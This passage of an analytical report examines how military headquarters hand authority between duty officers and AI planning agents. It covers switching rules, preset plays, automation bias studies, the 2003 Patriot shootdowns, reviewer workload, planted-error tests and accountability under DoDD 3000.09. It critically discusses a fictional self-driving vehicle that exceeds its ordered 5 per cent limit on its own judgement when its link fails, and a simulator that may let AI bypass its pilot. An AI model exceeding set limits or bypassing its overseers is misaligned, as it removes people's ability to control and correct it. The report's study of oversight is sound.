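Banik and Hovakimyan tested the method on a simulated four-rotor drone that moved only up and down and had to descend to a target height. With *h* at 0.3 and *a* at 0.2, the threshold was 0.6. Over 1,000 simulated flights, Flip-Team had an average cost of 40.5, compared with 43.2 for constant human control and 45.6 for constant autonomous control. These are reductions of 6 and 11 per cent, but the paper's conclusion gives 35 and 47 per cent, which contradicts its own results. A simpler rule, which gave the human control whenever the drone was far from its target, had a cost of 55.3, which was worse than not switching at all.

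This experiment differs greatly from command in a headquarters. Each flight lasted three seconds. The "human" was a second control program that was always ready to take over, and the researchers had written its values of *p* in advance. They also knew the equations of motion and every cost, whereas no such equation predicts how a brigade's position will develop after it loses its mechanics. Simpson and colleagues define command and control as the allocation of forces across a whole theatre, and explicitly separate it from the control of individual vehicles.

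The threshold is still useful. Banik and Hovakimyan suggest estimating *p* as the share of opportunities to override that the person takes. If the two switching costs are equal, the threshold is 0.5, so if the duty officer steps in uninvited only three times in ten when a move needs correcting, the division should make the agent ask. But a low raw count of overrides can mislead, because it may only mean that the agent has made few mistakes.

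### Preset plays

A headquarters that can't calculate the best moment to transfer authority can still agree on a few arrangements beforehand and call for them by name. Researchers call this playbook delegation, after the rehearsed moves of a sports team. A play is a template for reaching a goal, with some details left for the person or the machine to fill in. Van Tuijn and colleagues use a similar device, the interaction design pattern, which specifies how tasks are allocated, information is exchanged and authority shifts in a particular situation.

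According to the National Academies, experiments found that plays reduced workload, even in situations they were not designed for, and helped people control several drones. The division might write these four:

| Play | Who calls it | What changes | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jammed | Software, with an alert to the duty officer | The agent only proposes, and the staff drop the least urgent moves | The duty officer ends it after an hour of fresh reports |
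| Main effort moving | Operations officer | The agent may not order any move along the route | The operations officer confirms that the last vehicle has crossed |
| Surge | Duty officer | A deputy reviews half of the proposals | The watch ends |
| Cut off | The brigade, after 30 minutes without contact | The brigade moves its own maintenance units, and the agent stops moving them | Both headquarters confirm the link |

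Plays combine the adaptive and adaptable approaches because people write the conditions in advance and software can watch for them. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo recommend that the first adaptive systems leave decision authority with the operator. The software would ask permission to take over a task, or announce that it will take over unless the operator objects. It could act without permission only for specific tactical or safety responses. By this standard, software may call "Jammed" immediately if that only restricts the agent, but should ask before giving the agent more to do.

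When the National Academies reported in 2022, nobody had yet combined plays with advanced AI based on deep learning. A play fixes what a learned model may do, but the model can still behave differently each time the staff call the play. The division should therefore rehearse its plays again after every model update. People may also be slower to notice a problem when a single command starts a long series of tasks.

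### Letting software allocate the work

Software could also allocate authority itself. *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* (Paul, Durrmeyer et al., 2026) describes STAR-SKY, a flight simulator for testing such software. It combines sensor data, works out which tasks the pilot and the AI can each perform, and uses machine learning to predict who should do the next one. In manual mode, the pilot makes all the decisions. In dynamic mode, the AI recommends a takeover and the pilot accepts or rejects it. In automatic mode, the AI takes control when preset criteria are met.

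In a pilot study, participants flew a mission that involved carrying out strikes, refuelling and avoiding missile defences. Their average performance score was 64 per cent without assistance, 81 per cent with a conventional autopilot and 89 per cent in dynamic mode. Missed strikes fell from 33 to 8 per cent, and reported workload fell slightly.

The order of the flights may explain some of this. Everyone flew without assistance, then with the autopilot, then in dynamic mode, and then repeated the sequence, so they always flew in dynamic mode after practising in the other two. The averages are also consistent with as few as four participants. None of the six flights tested automatic mode, which transfers the most authority. Evidence matters most for that mode because Paul and colleagues say the system may let AI bypass the human when time is short.

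D'Urso (2026), in *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification*, reports flight tests of AI-capable F-16s with a human on the loop. In a headquarters, software that allocates work would add a second learned model, whose errors could give work to the wrong party even if the first model made no errors.

Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, simulated a team in which the allocation changes continuously as a person and an AI system learn from each other. The AI's authority changes at the rate

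0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared awareness − 0.25 × uncertainty.

In the scenario, a cyberattack on a coastal city's air defences might also cut hospital data links. During a one-hour planning window, the person and the AI assess whether the military advantage justifies the expected harm to civilians. For the first 30 minutes, learning, trust and delegated authority all grow. Trust then collapses too fast for the oversight mechanism to reduce the AI's authority gradually, so the authority falls abruptly. The score for proportionality, the legal balance between advantage and civilian harm, is positive for only 44 per cent of the hour, so under the model, the team should delay, abort or replan the attack.

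The formula helps explain the delay. Shared awareness starts at 0.25 and uncertainty is 0.35, so their terms cancel. If shared awareness stayed there, the AI's authority would keep rising as long as trust was above zero, even while trust was falling. A brake that responded to the fall in trust would act sooner.

No people took part in the simulation, and Maathuis and Cools chose the starting values and weights. They also made military advantage depend partly on the AI's authority, so some of the damage from withdrawing authority is built into the model. The simulation can't show how often real teams would fail this way, but it gives planners a good reason to check how quickly any automatic adjustment responds and how much work it returns to people at once.

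### How handovers fail

**Repeated switching.** One of the agents in Scerri's research group delayed the same meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. Every delay followed a rule it had learned, but the rule didn't account for the total nuisance of the delays. The division could have the same problem if the age of its reports hovers around the two-hour limit. If the function returns to the duty officer six times in an hour and each return requires five minutes of catching up, the officer spends half the hour catching up. The usual remedy is to make permission harder for the agent to regain than to lose. For example, the agent might lose permission when a report is two hours old, but regain it only after every report has stayed under that limit for an hour.

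**Confusion over who has control.** Scerri and colleagues point out that an agent that hands over a decision by email can't tell whether the person has read it. The agent then waits for the person, who assumes that the agent is dealing with the problem. The opposite can also happen, with both sides acting. For example, if jamming blocks the brigade's incoming messages but not its outgoing ones, the brigade calls "Cut off" and starts moving its maintenance units, while the division still receives its reports and sends orders for the same units.

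The division can prevent much of this by requiring the officer to acknowledge a handover before it takes effect, and by showing who currently holds authority on every screen. Vogl and colleagues recommend signalling clearly both when and why control is changing. Acknowledgement doesn't work when the link is broken, so the order needs a default that both sides can follow without communicating. In this case, the brigade's moves could take priority until both headquarters have confirmed the link, and the brigade could announce the play by any channel that still works.

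The transfer rule used a human error rate of 3 per cent. If an officer who has just looked up from another task errs 10 per cent of the time, handing over is worse than leaving the decision to the machine, even if the transfer is instant. Monitoring can also make people lose situation awareness. Mirsky and colleagues note that escalation doesn't work if the person lacks the context, time or expertise to decide.

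Skills also fade. A US safety committee for private and other general aviation warned that overreliance on autopilots and declining hand-flying skills can contribute to fatal crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground (Walsh, *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents*, November 2026).

Early warning helps supply the missing context. If the agent's reports are 20 minutes from passing the two-hour limit, it can alert the officer and send a short list of open moves, with the age of each report and the deadline for each decision. The National Academies cite studies in which periods of manual work kept operators more engaged and preserved their skills. To keep their own skills from fading, the staff could draft two moves by hand on every watch, which would take about 40 minutes at the earlier figure of 20 minutes per move. They should do this on quiet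 days too, since the first real handover will probably come on a busy one.

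## Checking that supervisors can still refuse

A handover gives the duty officer the formal right to refuse the agent's next proposal, but an officer who has lost track of the units or has 40 proposals waiting will probably approve it anyway. Richard and colleagues draw on human-factors research to list what a supervisor needs in order to intervene, and a headquarters can check for each item separately.

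| What the supervisor needs | How the duty officer could lose it | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate picture of the agent | An update or a week of memory changes how the agent behaves | Ask the officer to predict what the agent will propose next and where it is likely to be wrong |
| Situation awareness | The officer reads the agent's summaries and stops calling the brigades | Pause an exercise, hide the screens and ask which units are protecting the main effort |
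| The right to intervene | The order allows refusals, but the commander complains about each one | Have the officer refuse a proposal, and see whether the order stops and what happens to the officer |
| Time | The order goes out before the officer has finished reading | Measure the time between the alert and the last moment at which a refusal works |
| A manageable number of things to watch | The agent produces proposals faster than people can read them | Compare the hours of review needed with the hours available |

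In the studies that Richard and colleagues review, the time available was one of the best predictors of how well people took over from machines they supervised remotely or in groups. It often mattered more than experience. Assigning an experienced supervisor is therefore unlikely to make up for an agent that leaves ten seconds to read each proposal.

### Why supervision gets harder as the machine improves

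In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the ironies of automation. Designers automate the work they can and leave people the rest, which usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Watching is tiring, and people who no longer do the work by hand lose the skills they need to take over. The cases left to them are also the hardest, so they need more training than before.

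People who only monitor a system notice failures later and need time to work out what has been happening. Human-factors researchers call these problems out-of-the-loop effects. The National Academies attribute them to misplaced trust, lapses in vigilance, poor feedback from the machine, and the passivity of monitoring. Automation also frees people to do other work, which takes their attention away from the machine.

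This fits Onnasch and colleagues' lumberjack effect, in which more automation helps routine work but makes failures harder to recover from. Endsley later described an "automation conundrum" in which overseers of more reliable automation are less likely to know what they need to know when it fails.

An invented example shows why a headquarters could miss the problem. Suppose an update cuts the agent's error rate from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent. At eight moves a day, the duty officer used to see a bad proposal every two or three days and now sees one about every 25 days. The officer pays less attention and catches only 20 per cent of bad proposals, down from 80 per cent. On ordinary days the division is still better off, because only 0.4 per cent of moves are bad after review, compared with 1 per cent before the update. Then the enemy jams the radios and the agent's error rate rises to 14 per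 cent. The officer now lets through 11.2 bad moves in every 100 proposals, instead of the 2.8 that would have got through at the old level of attention.

Automation bias, or over-reliance on a machine, can lead a person to follow bad advice (an error of commission) or fail to act because the machine raised no alarm (an error of omission). *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review which found that people made more of these errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

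People can also trust a machine too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues write that the combat system of the American cruiser USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner in 1988, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the aircraft down. A headquarters that only tells its officers to be more sceptical may therefore replace too much trust with too little.

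### Experiments with aircraft identification

Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran the largest experiment on automation bias in a military task, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by features such as wing and tail shape. Participants did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds with a time limit of seven or ten seconds and with parts of the aircraft obscured.

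After most answers, participants received a recommendation and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", whether it was right, and whether its source had finished extensive testing or was still in training.

Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. After advice from the AI, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people who knew least about AI, peaked at 25 per cent for people with some background, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge makes people overconfident. People who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with over 25 per cent for people who got none right.

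The curve is better evidence of who defers to AI than of who defers too much, though, because these rates combine good and bad advice, and changing an answer isn't always a mistake. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, when guessing would have given 2.5. It is reasonable for someone who can barely do the task to take advice from a supposedly trained system.

Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier sample who were of similar age and had been to university. To measure automation bias, they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to identify it. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds, and the comparison group did so in 9.0 per cent. When Kahn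 and colleagues counted only rounds in which the AI was wrong, and adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI, the estimates were about 8 per cent for the cadets and 18 per cent for the comparison group. These adjusted figures are more useful to a headquarters because they estimate how often people accept bad advice.

Kahn and colleagues think military education and training in AI may explain the difference, but say they can't prove it. The cadets were much better at the task, getting 77 per cent of practice rounds right compared with 52 per cent, and statistical adjustment may not remove all of that advantage. The cadets also took the test three years later, when AI was more familiar. The test was a 12-minute survey for course credit, in conditions very different from a night watch under fire.

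Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, which would mean that the cadets' training did not reduce excessive distrust. They say the figure covers rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant. This is doubtful, because they count 516 such rounds for the cadets, about as many as all the easier rounds with AI advice (236 × 5 × 0.44 ≈ 519). The advice was right or wrong at random, so it should have contradicted the participant in only about half of those rounds. The 45 per cent therefore probably includes many participants who had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it.

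The cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answers when the adviser was described as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-placed confidence, but in the experiment the description was unrelated to the adviser's accuracy. With a learned model, such a description may also refer to an earlier version.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot is the US Army's main air and missile defence system. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if a person authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how the Army came to depend on the automatic mode. Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist, worked on the system over more than 35 years.

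The logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and a wrong identification is more likely. When Patriot entered service in 1984, Army guidance told crews not to use the automatic mode. The Army reversed this guidance after using the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. Hawley warned against the reversal in an unpublished 1992 paper. After the 2003 shootings, a senior member of the investigating team told Hawley that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

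On the night of 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot battery's software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The rules of engagement let them fire in self-defence, so they did, and their missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

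The crew made the formal decision, but the software had supplied the classification that justified it. The RAF board of inquiry found many contributory factors:

- The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them.
- The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power that triggered no warning in the cockpit.
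- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted identification signal.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had little information about other aircraft in the area.
- The Army had trained crews to react quickly and trust the system, and had not focused on recognising false alarms.

The board also concluded that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because its flight path was changing. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation found the crew had followed existing procedures. The crew had the right to refuse and a little time, but they didn't know how the software tended to fail and couldn't see the wider situation.

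**The F/A-18.** Commanders then wanted what Hawley calls a "second look" before any launch. Batteries could stay in automatic mode but had to keep their launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone switched a launcher to ready.

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White of the US Navy was flying an F/A-18 back to an aircraft carrier. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports the findings of US Central Command, which ran the war. A Patriot battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which also designated the jet as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery made the same mistake. The matching reports made all three crews "increasingly confident" that they were right. The command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, and White was killed.

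Hawley's account differs on the most important point. The "missile" on the screens was a false track caused by interference between radars. The tactical director at the command centre gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor then searched for the nonexistent missile and found White's aircraft.

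If Central Command's version is right, the command centre decided to fire based on bad information, whereas in Hawley's version nobody decided to fire. The safeguard depended on the tactical director remembering which mode the batteries were in, and the order that ended the delay also released the weapon.

The inquiries also disagreed about blame. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, who had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thinks the recommendation was hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command took no disciplinary action, although NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that the command's investigation found violations of standard launch procedures.

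The Defense Science Board (2005) judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success because it engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was protecting. But those missiles arrived among some 41,000 coalition flights. If the system mistook one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones. The board concluded that a largely automatic system, with crews trained to trust it, suited a heavy missile attack but not this war. It also criticised the identification equipment, which had performed poorly in many exercises, and the lack of information sharing between air-defence systems.

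*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that a series of operational tests before the war had shown Patriot misclassifying aircraft. Developers had not fully fixed the problem, and the crews' training did not cover it. Two of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units during the war hit friendly aircraft.

After the second shooting, the Air Force took away the batteries' right to fire even in self-defence and required specific permission for each shot. Getting that permission often takes too long when a ballistic missile is incoming. Hawley thinks the rule effectively removed Patriot from the war, and that it did no harm only because Iraq fired no more missiles. The Army later added checks on firing decisions and put similar incidents into its training. In operational tests in 2017, crews were still making such mistakes when events did not follow the script.

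The law had required "positive human control" of such systems for roughly 20 years, but Hawley writes that in practice this could mean little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". CNA (2018), an American research organisation that studies military operations, likewise argues that human control over the trigger alone won't adequately protect civilians from autonomous weapons. In both Patriot cases, the most important errors came before the launch decision.

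### Counting the reviewers

The easiest check on a headquarters is to calculate how many reviewers it needs. Suppose a planning tool sends 60 proposals an hour, and a person needs four minutes to review one properly. Reviewing them all takes 60 × 4 = 240 minutes of work every hour, so the headquarters needs at least four reviewers who do nothing else.

Four reviewers are too few in practice, because proposals arrive irregularly and a team with no spare time can't clear a backlog. In a standard queueing model, with random arrivals and review times that vary widely, the queue for four reviewers keeps growing. A proposal waits a little over two minutes on average before anyone opens it if there are five reviewers, and about half a minute if there are six.

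A single reviewer can properly study 15 of the 60 proposals. If the reviewer approves the rest unread, the tool determines the outcome in 75 per cent of cases by Aghion and Tirole's formula. Richard and colleagues point out that the software's output sets the workload in such an arrangement, whatever the number of staff, so officers have the least time per proposal when the battle is busiest. A headquarters should therefore do this calculation for its busiest hour, and cap the number of proposals if it can't find enough reviewers.

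### Why the approval rate isn't enough

A headquarters can easily count how often its officers approve the agent's proposals, but the result is ambiguous. As Richard and colleagues note, approval rates rise when the system becomes more reliable and also when approval becomes a habit. Here are two invented cases with 100 proposals each, in which the reviewer never rejects a good one:

| | Good model, careful reviewer | Poor model, inattentive reviewer |
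|---|---|---|
| Bad proposals | 2 | 10 |
| Share of bad proposals caught | 100% | 20% |
| Proposals rejected | 2 | 2 |
| **Approval rate** | **98%** | **98%** |
| **Bad proposals approved** | **0** | **8** |

Richard and colleagues recommend recording each rejection and the reason for it. This helps, but these records leave out the bad proposals that the officer missed. The division can estimate how many the officer misses by planting errors of its own.

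Suppose the division hides 20 bad proposals among the real ones over several weeks, and the duty officers catch 12. Their catch rate is 60 per cent. Twenty is a small sample, so the 95 per cent confidence range runs from roughly 39 to 78 per cent. With 60 caught out of 100, the range would narrow to between 50 and 69 per cent.

Even the smaller test suggests that the division was too optimistic in assuming its officers would catch 80 per cent of bad proposals. For units that protect the main effort, joint review made fewer errors than the staff alone only if officers caught more than 40 per cent. The best estimate of their catch rate is well above that, but the bottom of the range is just below it, so the division should test officers with more planted errors before relying on joint review for those units.

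The catch rate also makes the approval rate more informative. If officers reject 2 per cent of real proposals, all of them correctly, and catch 60 per cent of bad ones, the agent's true error rate is about 2/0.6 = 3.3 per cent. About 1.3 bad proposals in every 100 therefore get through. Given the range for the catch rate, that number could be anywhere from 0.6 to 3.1.

These estimates assume that the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones. A proposal to send tanks on an air mission would be too easy to catch and would make the officers seem more reliable than they are. The division could instead copy mistakes that the agent has made, such as relying on yesterday's plan. It should plant errors rarely, because officers who see one every ten minutes will be more alert than usual. Software must also prevent a planted proposal from becoming an order if an officer approves it.

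Some tests should cover omissions, which Kahn and colleagues' experiment couldn't measure. In an exercise, the division could stop the agent from reporting an urgent shortage and see whether anyone notices. The division should also count how many good proposals officers reject, since an officer who rejects everything would catch every planted error.

### Which remedies help

If officers catch too few errors, one response is to have the agent explain itself. Richard and colleagues find that making a system's workings more visible tends to improve situation awareness and performance, but that some designs add to the workload. Explanations can also increase over-reliance, especially if they are hard to follow or merely make the advice sound more plausible. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that oversimplified explanations can have the same effect, particularly on people who know little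 about AI. This is a serious risk for the division because language models can write a fluent justification for a bad proposal.

Facts that the officer can check are probably more useful than explanations. Besides the age of each report and the version of the plan, the screen could show which brigade would lose its mechanics. The research that Kahn and colleagues cite favours designs that make people verify advice independently. The division can test its screen by planting the same kinds of error with and without the explanations. If officers catch fewer errors when the explanations are shown, the division should remove them.

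Displays of uncertainty improve reliance in some tasks, according to Richard and colleagues, but they can mislead if the agent's confidence stays high while its reports go out of date. The National Academies add that a display helps only if someone looks at it. Since people are most likely to miss rare and unexpected events, a serious warning needs to interrupt whatever the officer is doing.

The Patriot cases are evidence both for and against forced delay. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado. The standby rule imposed a delay but did not save the F/A-18, because switching the launchers to ready could fire them. A delay should therefore end with a separate decision to act, and the officer should have something useful to do in the meantime, such as calling the brigade. A ten-minute delay does little harm in a maintenance unit, but there may be no time for one against a ballistic missile.

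A second review, like the division's check on its brigades' plans, helps only if the second reviewer makes different mistakes from the first. Two reviewers who each catch 60 per cent of bad proposals together catch 1 − 0.4² = 84 per cent if their misses are independent. Each mistaken report from the two Patriot batteries and the command centre made the others more confident, although they appeared to be checking one another. The second reviewer should therefore use a different source where possible and record a judgement before seeing the first reviewer's. This roughly doubles the work and would take at least eight people at 60 proposals an hour, so the division should reserve second reviews for moves that could endanger the main effort.

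The National Academies cite stronger evidence for periods of manual work, such as the two moves that the staff draft by hand on each watch. But practice on easy cases may not prepare anyone for a crisis. The Army's own inquiry criticised Patriot training for "rote drills", and Hawley observes that crews who are good at routines can wrongly believe they are ready for combat. Simulators have a similar weakness, because they can't easily reproduce the extreme situations in which people most need to intervene. The Defense Science Board, which Hawley quotes, recommended training crews on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises".

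The division could test this with an exercise in which the agent works well for several hours and then starts using an old plan, without warning to the duty officer. If the officer keeps approving the agent's proposals, the division should reduce the number of proposals or return the function to the staff until a repeat of the exercise goes better.

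## Assigning responsibility for decisions that machines shape

If a duty officer approves a bad proposal in war rather than in an exercise, the main effort could be left without its screening force, and someone would have to answer for the deaths. Answering for a decision means explaining it, facing discipline or prosecution if it broke the rules, and fixing whatever led to it. An AI agent can produce an explanation on request, but no court can punish it, and it has no rank or career to lose. Responsibility therefore stays with people even when effective authority has moved to software.

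In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official places responsibility for the lawful use of AI on "the human operator and the chain of command". That phrase covers everyone from a duty officer to the president, so it doesn't identify who should answer for a particular mistake. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) describes an analysis that divides the decisions behind an attack into 24 stages, from the political decision to go to war to the attack itself. When so many people contribute, it may be impossible to hold any one of them responsible, which ethicists call the problem of many hands.

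The last person in the chain is often the easiest to blame. Van Diggelen and colleagues write that someone who is handed a decision without enough time or information becomes a scapegoat for the system's faulty design. Researchers call this a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The reprimand that an Army board recommended after the second Patriot shooting of 2003 may be an example.

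A fairer rule is that people answer for the choices they could have made differently. A commander answers for delegating a function, a technician for the permissions on the agent's account, and a duty officer for errors that a careful person could have caught in the time available. To apply this rule, a headquarters needs to issue an order beforehand that assigns these duties to named people, and keep records of what each of them knew and could do.

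### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US policy on the subject is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. It dates from 2012 and requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The phrase has never had a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

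The directive doesn't require a person to approve each attack. Michael Horowitz, who ran the aircraft-identification experiment with Kahn, had the job of updating the directive at the Pentagon in 2022. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025) calls the human-in-the-loop requirement a myth and explains that the policy requires senior leaders to review some kinds of autonomous weapon. Yet the official who spoke to NOTUS cited the directive as evidence that a human operator "has always been in the loop". A planner who wants a person to approve a particular decision should therefore write that into the order rather than rely on the directive.

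The directive also applies only to weapon systems. As Rosen and Anderson-Samways pointed out, it leaves out software that ranks targets or courses of action, even though much of the effective authority moves to such software. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating the whole kill chain as a weapon system. This would probably bring some of that software under the directive, but the Pentagon would first have to change its definition of an autonomous weapon.

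The directive's text may be about to change. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The Pentagon appears to have published no new version by early December, so the latest public text is still the January 2023 update, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* lists as the most recent. In a letter, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) had asked the department how it would prevent enemies from manipulating autonomous weapons into causing friendly fire or civilian harm. He had received no reply when NOTUS published its article.

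Congress may add more detail. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill under which people must be able to supervise a system, intervene, stop it and take manual control. The military would also have to keep records of "target selection data and logic" and collect reports of failures and near misses. The Pentagon's testing office would have to check that systems work against enemies who adapt, although the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, the Arms Control Association reports. A narrower measure is already law. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* covers notification when the Pentagon waives the directive.

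The Senate draft would also ban the use of AI in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. A separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would ban AI from nuclear targeting, but the draft would not. Under the draft, a person would have to make the final decision to launch, but software could still help determine where the weapons were aimed.

### Human control in international talks

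Governments have agreed that people should have some role in the use of autonomous weapons, but they describe that role in different words.

| Who | Wording |
|---|---|
| US directive | "appropriate levels of human judgment" |
| UN expert group on autonomous weapons | "context-appropriate human judgement and control" |
| 42 states, in a joint statement to that group in September 2025 | "meaningful human control" |
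| British defence ministry | "meaningful human control", through "context-appropriate human involvement" |
| NATO | "appropriate levels of judgment and care" |

Hepworth and colleagues report that the UN group replaced "meaningful human control" with its present wording. The British, NATO and 42-state wordings are taken from The Cove, the Australian Army's professional website, which notes that Australia did not join the 42 states.

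A captain who sets an air-defence system to fire automatically for an hour has exercised judgement about the conditions, but has control only if someone on the ship can stop the system once an airliner comes into view. The UN wording calls for both judgement and control, but "context-appropriate" leaves each state to decide how much of either a situation requires.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that, according to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", and that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that agreement, according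 to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026).

Even if both governments meant what Bessent described, involvement is a weaker standard than control. An officer who approves a list of targets without reading it is still involved in the decision. Without agreed records of what people saw and changed, neither country could tell whether the other's officers were doing more than approving lists they had not read.

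### Human control or human command

The idea of meaningful human control arose from a fear that autonomous weapons would operate unsupervised over wide areas for long periods. It has no single definition, but Hepworth and colleagues cite two reviews that found four common elements: a trained operator with reliable information, the means and time to intervene, a well-tested and predictable system, and an accountability framework covering the system from design to retirement.

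Van Diggelen and colleagues give a stricter version. They define a moral decision as one that affects human values such as life, privacy or freedom. They require that people be able to make all such decisions and that machines make none, though a machine may carry out a decision a person has already made. A guided torpedo does this when it hits the ship that the firing crew chose. An uncrewed boat with orders to attack anything it classifies as a threat comes much closer to making the decision itself. Van Diggelen and colleagues accept that nobody can draw an exact line between the two.

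Their definition also rules out any autonomous behaviour that influences the outcome of a moral decision. A headquarters that took this literally could not use software to rank targets, even if a person approved every strike. Few current decision-support systems would meet this definition. It is probably too strict for an army to adopt, but it covers the earlier stages of a decision, which a rule about final approval does not.

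People can exercise control in advance, when they have time to think, or at the moment of action, when they know more about the situation but may have only seconds to decide. Van Diggelen and colleagues therefore recommend making as many moral decisions as possible beforehand and leaving people able to adjust the plan later.

Hepworth and colleagues would put much more weight on the earlier decisions. They argue that constant supervision reduces speed, needs a radio link that the enemy will try to jam, and fits badly with armed forces' existing practice of assigning responsibility through command. They call their extension of mission command to machines "meaningful human command". Devitt introduced the term in 2023, taking the idea from advance directives, in which patients specify their future medical care. In Hepworth and colleagues' version, accountability would rest more on the whole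 unit's training, testing and doctrine, and less on whether one person could stop the machine.

The obvious objection to holding commanders responsible for a machine's acts is that they may be unable to foresee or stop them. When a commander delegates to a captain, the captain becomes responsible for how the company carries out the order, and a court can try the captain for a crime. If a machine replaces the captain, nobody holds that share of the responsibility. The commander could formally accept it, but this would mean little if they had no influence over the act.

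Hepworth and colleagues reply that a chain of human decisions always leads to the use of an autonomous system, so a chain of responsibility always exists. This shows that an inquiry will always have someone to question, but it doesn't answer the objection that none of those people may have known enough to prevent what happened.

Their reply is more convincing if the commander answers for the decision to delegate, meaning whether it was reasonable to give this function to this version of the agent under these conditions. A person made that decision with time to think, and the division's allocation record contains the evidence for it. An inquiry can judge the decision even if nobody could have predicted the particular mistake.

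With a learned model, that evidence goes out of date. A commander who keeps using the agent after an untested update has in effect delegated the function again, this time without evidence. Meaningful human command therefore seems reasonable for moving maintenance units, where tests are practical and the division can survive an error. In a strike, one error may kill many people, so the commander also needs a way to intervene.

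### What an order to a machine should state

Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their idea with a fictional story. A commander has to get a wounded soldier to a field hospital, and enemy missiles make a helicopter too dangerous. A self-driving vehicle offers three routes, and the commander picks one that is partly hidden by trees. The vehicle must put concealment ahead of speed and report immediately if it becomes more exposed than expected. If a change of route adds more than 5 per cent to the journey time, the vehicle must notify the commander and recommend what to do.

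On the way, the vehicle slows down because it is raising too much dust. This adds 2 to 3 per cent, which is within the limit. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the only practical detour adds 7 per cent. The vehicle sends the commander a message, but it doesn't get through, and the vehicle takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of the detour partway through and approves it.

Hepworth and colleagues present this as mission command working well. But the order did not cover a lost link, so the vehicle decided for itself that it could exceed its limit. If the soldier had died during the detour, nobody could have said for certain whether the vehicle had obeyed its orders. The commander's approval came too late to change the vehicle's decision. One more sentence in the order would have fixed this, such as "If you cannot reach me, you may add up to 10 per cent."

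They also use the story to revise a 2020 assessment by Bunker, who thought machines could follow a commander's intent and show disciplined initiative only in some contexts. They say machines can do both, but can show initiative only within set bounds. Because the vehicle is fictional and behaves as well as they want it to, the story is better as a guide to writing orders than as evidence about machines.

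An order for the division's agent might contain these entries:

| Subject | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Keep the brigades' vehicles running without delaying the main effort |
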